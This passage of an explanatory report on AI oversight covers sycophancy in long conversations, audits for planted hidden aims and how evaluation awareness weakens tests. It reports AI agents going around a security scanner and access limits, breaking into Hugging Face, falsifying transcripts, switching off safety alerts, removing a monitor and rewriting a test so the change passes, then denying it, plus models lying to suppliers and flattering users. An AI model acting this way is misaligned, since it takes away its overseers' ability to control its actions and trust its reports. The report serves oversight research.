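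Some of these collapses come close to deception. Several of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues checked whether the correct position still appeared there when the model gave way. On false beliefs, it appeared in 83% of the collapses they could check for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude. In a conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek gave way at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out, so a user who saw only the reply would have had no sign of that reasoning.

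### Does each extra turn make a model weaker?

Collapse rates cannot fall as the number of turns grows, because a conversation that has collapsed stays in the count. To learn whether a model becomes more likely to collapse as an argument goes on, we need the risk of collapse at each turn among conversations that have not yet collapsed.

We can calculate that risk from Tang and colleagues' results on false beliefs, pooling the four models in the table and excluding failures in the first reply. It is about 12% per turn up to turn 10, about 5% between turns 11 and 15, and about 3% after that. The risk probably drops because the weakest models and the easiest questions to get wrong fail early, leaving the firmest cases. That sorting could hide some gradual weakening. Still, the simplest reading is that persistent users succeed because they get many chances, rather than because each objection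 makes the next one more powerful.

Repeated pressure isn't always more effective than pressure in a single message. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the two in models that handle both images and text. Spreading the pressure over several turns made the models' reasoning more sycophantic on questions about pathology images, but less sycophantic on every other set of questions. Similarly, Aaron Fanous and colleagues found in 2025 that models agreed more readily with a belief in the user's first message than with one raised later as an objection. A user who is judging a model can therefore bias its answers by stating a belief in the opening question.

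Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns about traffic lights. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise *SPINE* for resembling a cross-examination, and they wrote 500 more ordinary scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the model to justify manipulated test data. They tested eight models that were current in September 2026. Some of the failure rates on the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy were:

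| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt that prioritises accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 7% |

With the standard prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest failure rate, at 26%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had failed.

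Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, compared with the 80% expected if failures were equally likely in all five replies. The difference is partly by design, since many scenarios have the user build up pressure gradually. Still, a test with only one message would have missed most of the failures.

The instruction to prioritise accuracy made a larger difference than the choice of model. Gemini with the instruction did far better than Grok without it. But the instruction also made all eight models more likely to ignore or dismiss users' feelings, and users may like such models less.

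*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more flattery in newer models. However, the comparison used only replies to opening messages, so it can't rule out a trend in longer conversations.

### When the model knows the user

A real user may have weeks of conversation history with a model, which simulated users lack. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students ask a chatbot their everyday questions for two weeks in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each.

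The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" In all ten cases, the forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without background, then with a student's whole conversation, and then with a *memory profile*, a summary of what the conversation revealed about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without background and the estimated change in percentage points.

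| Model | No background | With whole conversation | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Length does not seem to be the main cause, because for three of the five models a summary had a much larger effect than the whole conversation. The prompt that came with the summary also told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the context itself. Length may still have some effect of its own, since sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini when the researchers filled the same amount of space with unrelated conversations.

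Many chatbots keep a similar profile of their users, so an overseer who starts a new session to remove the influence of earlier questions may not succeed unless the memory feature is off.

Models can also drift without pressure from the user. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) describes a finding by Philippe Laban and colleagues that models given an incomplete request make premature assumptions, which compound over the following turns. A user who never noticed the first assumption may mistake the later answers for independent support. As with sycophancy, the conversation gets longer without adding new evidence, but here the assumption is the model's own.

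### What users notice

The audits measure how a model behaves but not whether anyone notices it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

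People who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. Some participants called sycophantic models "objective" or "honest".

In another experiment, the researchers gave everyone AI-written replies but told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who believed an AI had written the replies trusted them less, but sycophantic replies swayed them just as much as the other participants.

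Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval but included no neutral model, so some of the extra trust may reflect dislike of criticism. The live conversations all had eight turns, so the experiment can't show whether longer ones would have made people more suspicious or more convinced.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4 Mini given different instructions, with an ordinary version as a baseline. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time when a simulated user kept challenging it, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for a strongly sycophantic one. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it for feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.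 Their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

A team that relied on user ratings to find sycophantic models would therefore have flagged the wrong one. But the topics were matters of opinion, and nobody had asked participants to watch for flattery. People might spot sycophancy more easily when a model's agreement leads to visible mistakes.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students who were new to machine learning each use two chatbots to repair faulty programs. The chatbots were similar, except that one confirmed the student's misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% with the other, and their programs performed worse. Even so, 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two, and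 students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The study was small, and the students could not easily tell good advice from bad because they were novices, but an overseer whose AI system knows more than they do has the same difficulty.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected ChatGPT users' accounts of how they spotted sycophancy. Some recognised stock praise, such as "Perfect" at the start of a reply. Others compared the answer with a book, a web search or another model, or asked again while pretending to be a different person. Most of these methods bring in evidence from outside the conversation or change what the model knows about the user's opinion, and none needs a long conversation. The accounts come from people who spotted sycophancy, so we can't use them to estimate how many others missed it.

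Studies lasting several weeks have mostly measured outcomes other than whether users notice sycophancy. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. Heavier users reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on the chatbot, though lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial didn't test whether anyone became better or worse at noticing sycophancy.

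Prolonged use might also reduce people's access to other opinions. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people who use a sycophantic AI come to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. Someone who talks less to friends and colleagues loses a source of disagreement that might have exposed the AI's flattery.

### How agreement becomes certainty

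A user can become almost certain of something after a short conversation that contains no evidence at all. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a program is safe, which means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. They ask an AI assistant, which agrees. The user thinks that agreement is 1.5 times as likely if the program is safe as if it isn't. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, and under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each reply multiplies the odds by it:

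odds after n agreeing replies = 1.5 × 1.5ⁿ

After five replies, the user's odds that the program is safe are about 11 to 1, or 92%. After ten, they are about 86 to 1, or 99%. But turns from one partner often repeat the same evidence, and if the assistant just echoes the user, they repeat only the user's own opinion. The assistant would then have agreed whether or not the program was safe, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the user should still be 60% sure after any number of replies.

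*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a less extreme case, in which the chatbot has some real evidence. The user starts undecided about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user states a view, picked at random in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Normally it reports one at random. With probability π, it instead gives the report that would most strengthen the view the user just stated, inventing one if necessary. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

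The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot doesn't favor any particular conclusion, but if a few misleading facts make the user slightly more likely to voice the false view, the chatbot confirms it, and the user becomes more likely to voice it again.

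This user does the arithmetic perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. To test whether a warning would help, Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but has to estimate how often it does so (π) during the conversation. Informed users were much less likely to end up certain of the falsehood. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still did so significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the sycophancy was so obvious that they learnt to ignore the chatbot. A developer who cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 80% to 40% could therefore make informed users more likely to become certain of a falsehood, because occasional sycophancy is harder to detect.

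Making the chatbot truthful did not fully solve the problem either. A chatbot that could report only real facts, but chose the ones that suited the user, misled uninformed users less often than one that could invent facts, though it was more effective at misleading informed users. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them.

The remaining risk to an informed user is small, however. Because this user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, probability theory implies that no more than about 1% of conversations can lead to 99% certainty in the falsehood, however long they last. This is an average over all the values of π that the user considered possible at the start. The limit does not apply to the uninformed user, so in this model a long conversation is dangerous mainly for someone who is wrong about how the chatbot produces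 its replies. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a very small rate would affect many people if a billion use chatbots.

Real users don't calculate like this, and they may not discount what a chatbot tells them even when they suspect it of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite the publicized cases of Eugene Torres, who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

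### The same conversation seen from outside

Such conversations look very different to an outsider. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to check every message for 28 behaviours they had defined. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21%.

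The language model received each message with only the three before it, so recognising the flattery didn't require the whole history. Romantic messages and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues can't tell whether such messages kept people talking or long conversations produced them, because users chose when to stop.

In the interview experiments, people who watched were less trusting than the interviewer. Moore and colleagues' study doesn't establish that outsiders also see what participants miss, because the researchers knew that every log came from someone who had suffered harm, and they were looking for the causes. Most of the users also recognised the problem eventually, or they wouldn't have volunteered their logs. We don't know what they would have answered if someone had asked them halfway through.

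The audits also give outsiders an advantage because the scorer in *SPINE* has the correct answer, which a user who believes the false claim doesn't. Telling the user the answer might remove most of the gap between them. Outsiders don't always agree with each other. When Pulipaka and colleagues had people rate conversations for sycophancy, the raters' agreement was only 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

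None of these studies compared users' and outside readers' judgments of the same conversation at the same point. Researchers still need to measure each group's d′ for telling sycophantic assistants from honest ones after different numbers of turns. They could randomly assign people to conversations of 5, 25 or 100 turns on questions with known answers. Some people would get an assistant that gives in to pressure, and others would get one that changes its position only when the user offers a good reason. The honest assistant would need to change its position sometimes, because otherwise people could get a perfect score by treating every change as sycophancy.

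At the end, users would say whether the assistant had given in without good reason. Readers with no stake would answer the same question from the log, and half of them would also receive the correct answers. If users' d′ fell as conversations got longer but the d′ of readers without the answers did not, involvement in the conversation would be the likely cause. If only the readers with the answers did well, having a source to check against would matter more for users than being less involved in the conversation.

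## Long agent tasks and audits for hidden aims

An AI agent may work for hours while the person who gave it the task does something else. That person then learns what happened from the agent's report, a log or any damage it caused. A long run gives an agent more chances to misbehave, but this helps an overseer detect a problem only if someone notices the misbehavior. In 2026, OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks before the company understood what they were doing.

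### A simulated year in business

Some deception takes time, such as making a promise and later breaking it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. The test measures whether the model stays coherent and makes a profit, but it also gives the model chances to deceive.

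In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing machines and email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money. It also lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models, as *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports. A test that stopped once the models had agreed on a price would have missed the broken promises. (Keeping them would have meant fixing prices, so neither course was exactly honourable.)

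Futurism describes another run in which Claude steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. Only someone who still had the earlier messages could have recognised the denial as a lie.

These results don't show that models become more deceptive over time. A longer simulation contains more deals, so it will contain more broken ones even if the model is equally dishonest throughout. To test whether deception increases, Andon Labs would need to compare the share of deals broken early in the year with the share broken late. Deception also varies greatly between models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a step back in Claude Fable 5.

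Long deployments also reveal incompetence. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real shop. The shop failed to make a profit in its first phase, which IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes to mistakes and exploitable discounts that compounded over time. From the accounts alone, an overseer could not have told whether the model was working against the business or running it badly.

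### Failures that short tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides better evidence that long tasks bring out new misbehaviour. OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. When staff began to use it, they saw kinds of misbehaviour that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. A half-hour test would not have revealed a violation by the new model or the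 earlier ones.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it found a way past the scanner. OpenAI points out that a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve even if each step looks acceptable alone. The model had written in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner, so noticing the workaround required paying attention to the comments, not detecting a lie.

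Some misbehaviour in long runs may happen because the agent forgets its instructions, which is a simpler explanation than a hidden aim. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. If an agent ignores a restriction after following it for five hours, the overseer has found a real problem but can't conclude that the agent had been hiding an aim.

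Staff also seem to miss some interactions that an automated monitor can catch. AI News reports that a monitor based on GPT-5.4 flagged every interaction that OpenAI's employees had reported, and others that would probably have gone unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face attack

The largest case began when OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skill on isolated computers that could fetch software only from a shared internal store. The agents found ways to use the store to message each other and reach the internet. In July 2026 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat on the tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

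In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work. OpenAI set the limits on how long they worked, so this evidence is closer to an experiment with assigned run lengths than most evidence from real incidents is. It suggests that longer runs bring out misbehaviour.

Task difficulty mattered too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. An overseer who gave agents plenty of time but only solvable tasks might have seen very little of this.

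People had several chances to notice. Agents began leaving messages in May, and around 26 May an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. The table shows what happened next.

| Date | What staff learnt | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led them to agents using the store as a message board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
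| 5 July | The store had failed under heavy use by agents, and someone had created an unauthorised account | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and began to investigate |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials were among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

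By 20 July the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. The companies realised they were investigating the same incident when they compared stolen credentials and other records. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

More time produced more evidence, but staff kept treating it as a series of separate security problems. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The agents weren't even trying hard to fool people. They wrote openly about cheating in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers rather than the software that graded them.

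Reading the record afterwards was also hard. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI working from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Even if they had divided the transcripts among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each one. They relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading, which they describe as often unreliable.

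The records weren't entirely accurate either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

### Thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another case, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers used the site's edit history to rebuild pages that had since disappeared.

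The activity went back to mid-May, and OpenAI had known about it for weeks without publicly disclosing it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Other researchers traced the same agents to more sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher, where the agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July (Fortune, 2026). Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed tens of thousands of requests from agents to a single address.

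The evidence was on public pages, so none of these researchers needed to talk to the agents. A glance at DSEwiki's recent changes would have shown that something odd was going on, but there was little reason to check a site that hardly anyone used.

Public information about such cases is limited. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades incidents by the oversight needed to catch them, but notes that public descriptions often contain too little information to grade them easily.

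### What agents leave out of their reports

An overseer with little time will probably read the agent's final report and skip the log. Two cases from 3 and 6 October 2026 (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026) show how much such a report can omit. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes them.

In the first, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel, and told it not to post anything there. When the safety monitor ran into trouble, the agent decided this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts and had them switched off. The monitor kept recording problems but no longer alerted anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but didn't reveal that it had had the alerts switched off.

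Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying code from another project. It also replaced a test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. The agent reported that the work was finished and didn't mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said it hadn't.

That user asked the right question but got a false answer. Reading the changed code would have shown that it was false. OpenAI didn't automatically stop either run, and Zorz reports that the company has seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

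OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. The reports and code fit both explanations. OpenAI plans to tell them apart by testing the models in paired situations, restarting runs from the same point to see how often they go the same way, and examining the models' internal activity.

### Audits for planted aims

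Auditors can look for hidden aims without waiting for an incident. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to find unintended ways to score well, which is called *reward hacking*, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of people who didn't know the aim then investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it.

This is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Researchers can't repeat the exercise with the same people, who now know the answer, so they have turned to AI investigators, which can start afresh any number of times.

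For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted the hidden behaviours by training some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. At first, many of the models readily revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model. It stopped after writing 25,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models produce, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

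Every investigator had the same budget, so its length can't explain the differences between the tools they used.

| What the investigator could use | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and records of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of what the model would write as the user | 53.2% |
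| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the responses. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask the model to continue a text, it never did.

Variety helps most when a behaviour has a narrow trigger. One type of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Investigators rarely found this through ordinary chat, since they had no reason to claim to work there. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, investigators found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two such models.

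These gains may not carry over to harder cases. Against models that had learnt from demonstrations and been trained more strongly not to confess, average success across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigators were also AI models, so their success rates don't measure how well people would do.

### Many conversations or long ones

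An auditor with a fixed amount of time can hold many short conversations or a few long ones. Petri offers a partial comparison, because it turns each scenario it is given into a conversation of several turns. Investigators who could read Petri's records identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 for investigators with ordinary chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the investigators with ordinary chat did better, succeeding in 60 of 64 runs compared with 37 of 64 for those with Petri's records. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that a single question doesn't consistently bring out.

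This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer conversations. Investigators with ordinary chat could also have multi-turn conversations, and Petri's scenarios covered different subjects. Reading Petri's records also led investigators to question the model only about a third as often.

Suppose an auditor has 300 turns. One system misbehaves openly whenever a certain subject comes up, which happens in 5% of conversations. Another misbehaves on 5% of turns, but only from turn 21 of a conversation. A third system is harder to catch because it misbehaves only when the subject has come up and the conversation has reached turn 21. The table shows the chance that the misbehaviour appears at least once in each case.

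| How the auditor spends 300 turns | Needs the subject | Needs a late turn | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 conversations of 5 turns | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 conversations of 30 turns | 40% | 99% | 18% |
| 3 conversations of 100 turns | 14% | Over 99% | 14% |

An auditor who doesn't know which kind of system this is should vary both the length and the subjects of the conversations. But if the misbehaviour appears only when a conversation is long enough and on the right subject, dividing the 300 turns into conversations of equal length gives at most about a 22% chance of seeing it, whatever length the auditor chooses.

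Two of AuditBench's hidden behaviours develop over a conversation. One model becomes more and more enthusiastic, and another becomes more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Petri's summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, which a longer conversation can reveal, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

### How people supervise longer runs

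Most people who supervise agents are mainly trying to get work done, not audit the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

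Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users still monitoring the agent but no longer checking every step. That may be right, but people who approve each action can refuse it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). Another was that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users can interrupt for either reason without suspecting that the agent is hiding something.

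Users also chose how much they used Claude Code. Those who distrusted it may have stopped long before their 750th session, which would raise the rate of automatic approval among those who remained even if nobody had changed their habits.

Harder tasks get less human attention at each step. In other companies' software, 87% of requests to use a tool had some human involvement when the task was among the simplest, compared with 67% when it was complex. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but an agent with something to hide could choose not to ask.

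Even when people are asked to approve each request, they rarely refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it warns of "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention, because we don't know which requests they should have refused. The 7% they refused could be exactly the bad requests, or it could be all harmless ones, with every bad request approved.

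The idea that people become less careful over a session is also unproven, though it would fit the research on fading attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests grows. Most of the developers in that study found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had fallen.

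Few people read everything a long run produces. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), programmers had a tool that showed each step of an agent's work. They usually started from the conversation with the agent, used an overview to find the part they wanted and then looked at the details. This is an efficient way to answer a question, but if an agent removes a monitor without mentioning it, the user has no reason to look for that step.

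Programmers seem aware of the danger. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real programming sessions and found that the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's output. However, users can only correct faults they can see.

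Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code with a defect that the checks missed. Researchers could adapt this design to test whether longer runs make people worse at finding a hidden defect, by planting the same defect in runs randomly assigned to last ten minutes or three hours.

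### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make that assumption false. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tracks how often the model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. But OpenAI counts only reasoning that the model writes out, so it would miss cases where the model recognizes a test without writing that down.

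A longer test can be more realistic, because real work takes time and comes with old files, half-finished tasks and interruptions. But it also gives the model more chances to detect something artificial, such as a colleague who always replies instantly or a company with no customers.

Suppose a system misbehaves on 0.5% of turns. If it never recognises that it is being tested, a test of 600 turns has a 95% chance of including at least one incident. Now suppose that on each turn the system also has a 1% chance of recognising the test, and behaves perfectly from then on. The chance of seeing any misbehaviour falls to about 33%, and extending the test would not raise it further. A clean record after 600 turns is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour when the system can recognise the test.

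Recognizing a test can also make agents behave worse. This happened with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. METR found that they had read the research paper behind the test and expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating. They put a lot of work into defeating this check, which didn't exist. A shorter test would have given them less time to work out how to cheat.

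OpenAI later tested GPT-6 Astra in conditions modelled on the incident, and Transformer reports that it cheated in 0.0% of runs. The company may have fixed the problem, or the model may only behave well when a test resembles that incident. Because the figure is rounded, the model could still have cheated in almost one run in 2,000.

Real work is the most realistic test of a model. OpenAI now argues for pairing tests with limited, monitored use, where the model has no artificial setting to recognise. But any harm the model causes there is also real. Even in the programming competition, which OpenAI ran as an internal test, other participants saw the model's unauthorised post and used its method before the company could take it down.

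## How to design an oversight session

Anyone planning an interview, audit or review of an AI system must decide how long it lasts, who takes part and what evidence they can use. Few experiments have compared these options in sessions where people try to catch a deceptive or misaligned system, and some choices have more support than others. We label a choice *directly tested* if researchers have tried it in an experiment with AI systems, *inferred from research on people* if the evidence comes from human liars or from reviewers in other jobs, and *untested* if only reasoning or expert opinion supports it.

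### One long session or several

Suppose an auditor has 240 turns to spend on one system. The unwanted behaviour is possible in 25% of scenarios. In those scenarios, it never appears in the first 20 turns, then has a 2% chance of appearing on each turn. The auditor picks a new scenario at random for each session and always recognises the behaviour when it appears.

A session of 60 turns has 40 turns in which the behaviour could appear. If the scenario is suitable, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Only a quarter of scenarios are suitable, so the chance for any one session is about 14%. Over four sessions, the chance is 1 − 0.86⁴, or 45%. The first row of the table compares this with other ways to divide the turns, and each later row changes one assumption.

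| Assumptions | 1 session of 240 | 4 of 60 | 8 of 30 | 40 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 25% | 45% | 31% | 0% |
| Possible in every scenario | 99% | 96% | 80% | 0% |
| Can start on the first turn | 25% | 54% | 62% | 69% |
| 10% chance per turn instead of 2% | 25% | 68% | 76% | 0% |
| Starts only after turn 50 | 24% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

A single long session will almost certainly reveal the behaviour if the scenario is suitable, but the auditor gets only one try at picking a suitable scenario. Each extra session gives another try but uses another 20 turns before the behaviour can appear. Eight sessions use 160 of the 240 turns this way, and forty sessions of six turns each all end too early for it to appear. Four sessions of 60 turns would work best, but three of 80 or five of 48 would do almost as well, so the auditor doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

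Long sessions are better when the behaviour is slow to start or possible everywhere, and short ones are better when it starts early or happens often. If it starts only after turn 50, two sessions of 120 turns give a 34% chance, higher than for any option in the table.

In practice, the chance of a hidden behaviour appearing may change from turn to turn. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports about 84,500 games in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Models took the small reward in roughly 17% of games. They did so on the first step in about 6% of games, and the average risk on each later step was under 1%. Some of this drop probably occurs because the models most likely to take the small reward do so early, which ends their games. If a hidden behaviour followed the same pattern, many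 short sessions would find it sooner than a few long ones.

Auditors should therefore still vary both the length and the subjects of their sessions. The advice on length is untested, since nobody has randomly assigned auditors to different ways of dividing their time. AuditBench directly tested varying the prompts, but only with AI investigators. Auditors should also turn off the system's memory between sessions, which Jain and colleagues' experiments directly support.

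### When to stop

The simplest plan is to fix the session's length in advance. This can waste time on a system whose misbehavior is obvious within five minutes, but letting the judge stop at any point can lead to false accusations. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps rechecking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a "significant" result even if there is nothing to find. In the same way, an auditor who continues until something looks suspicious will end up accusing honest systems.

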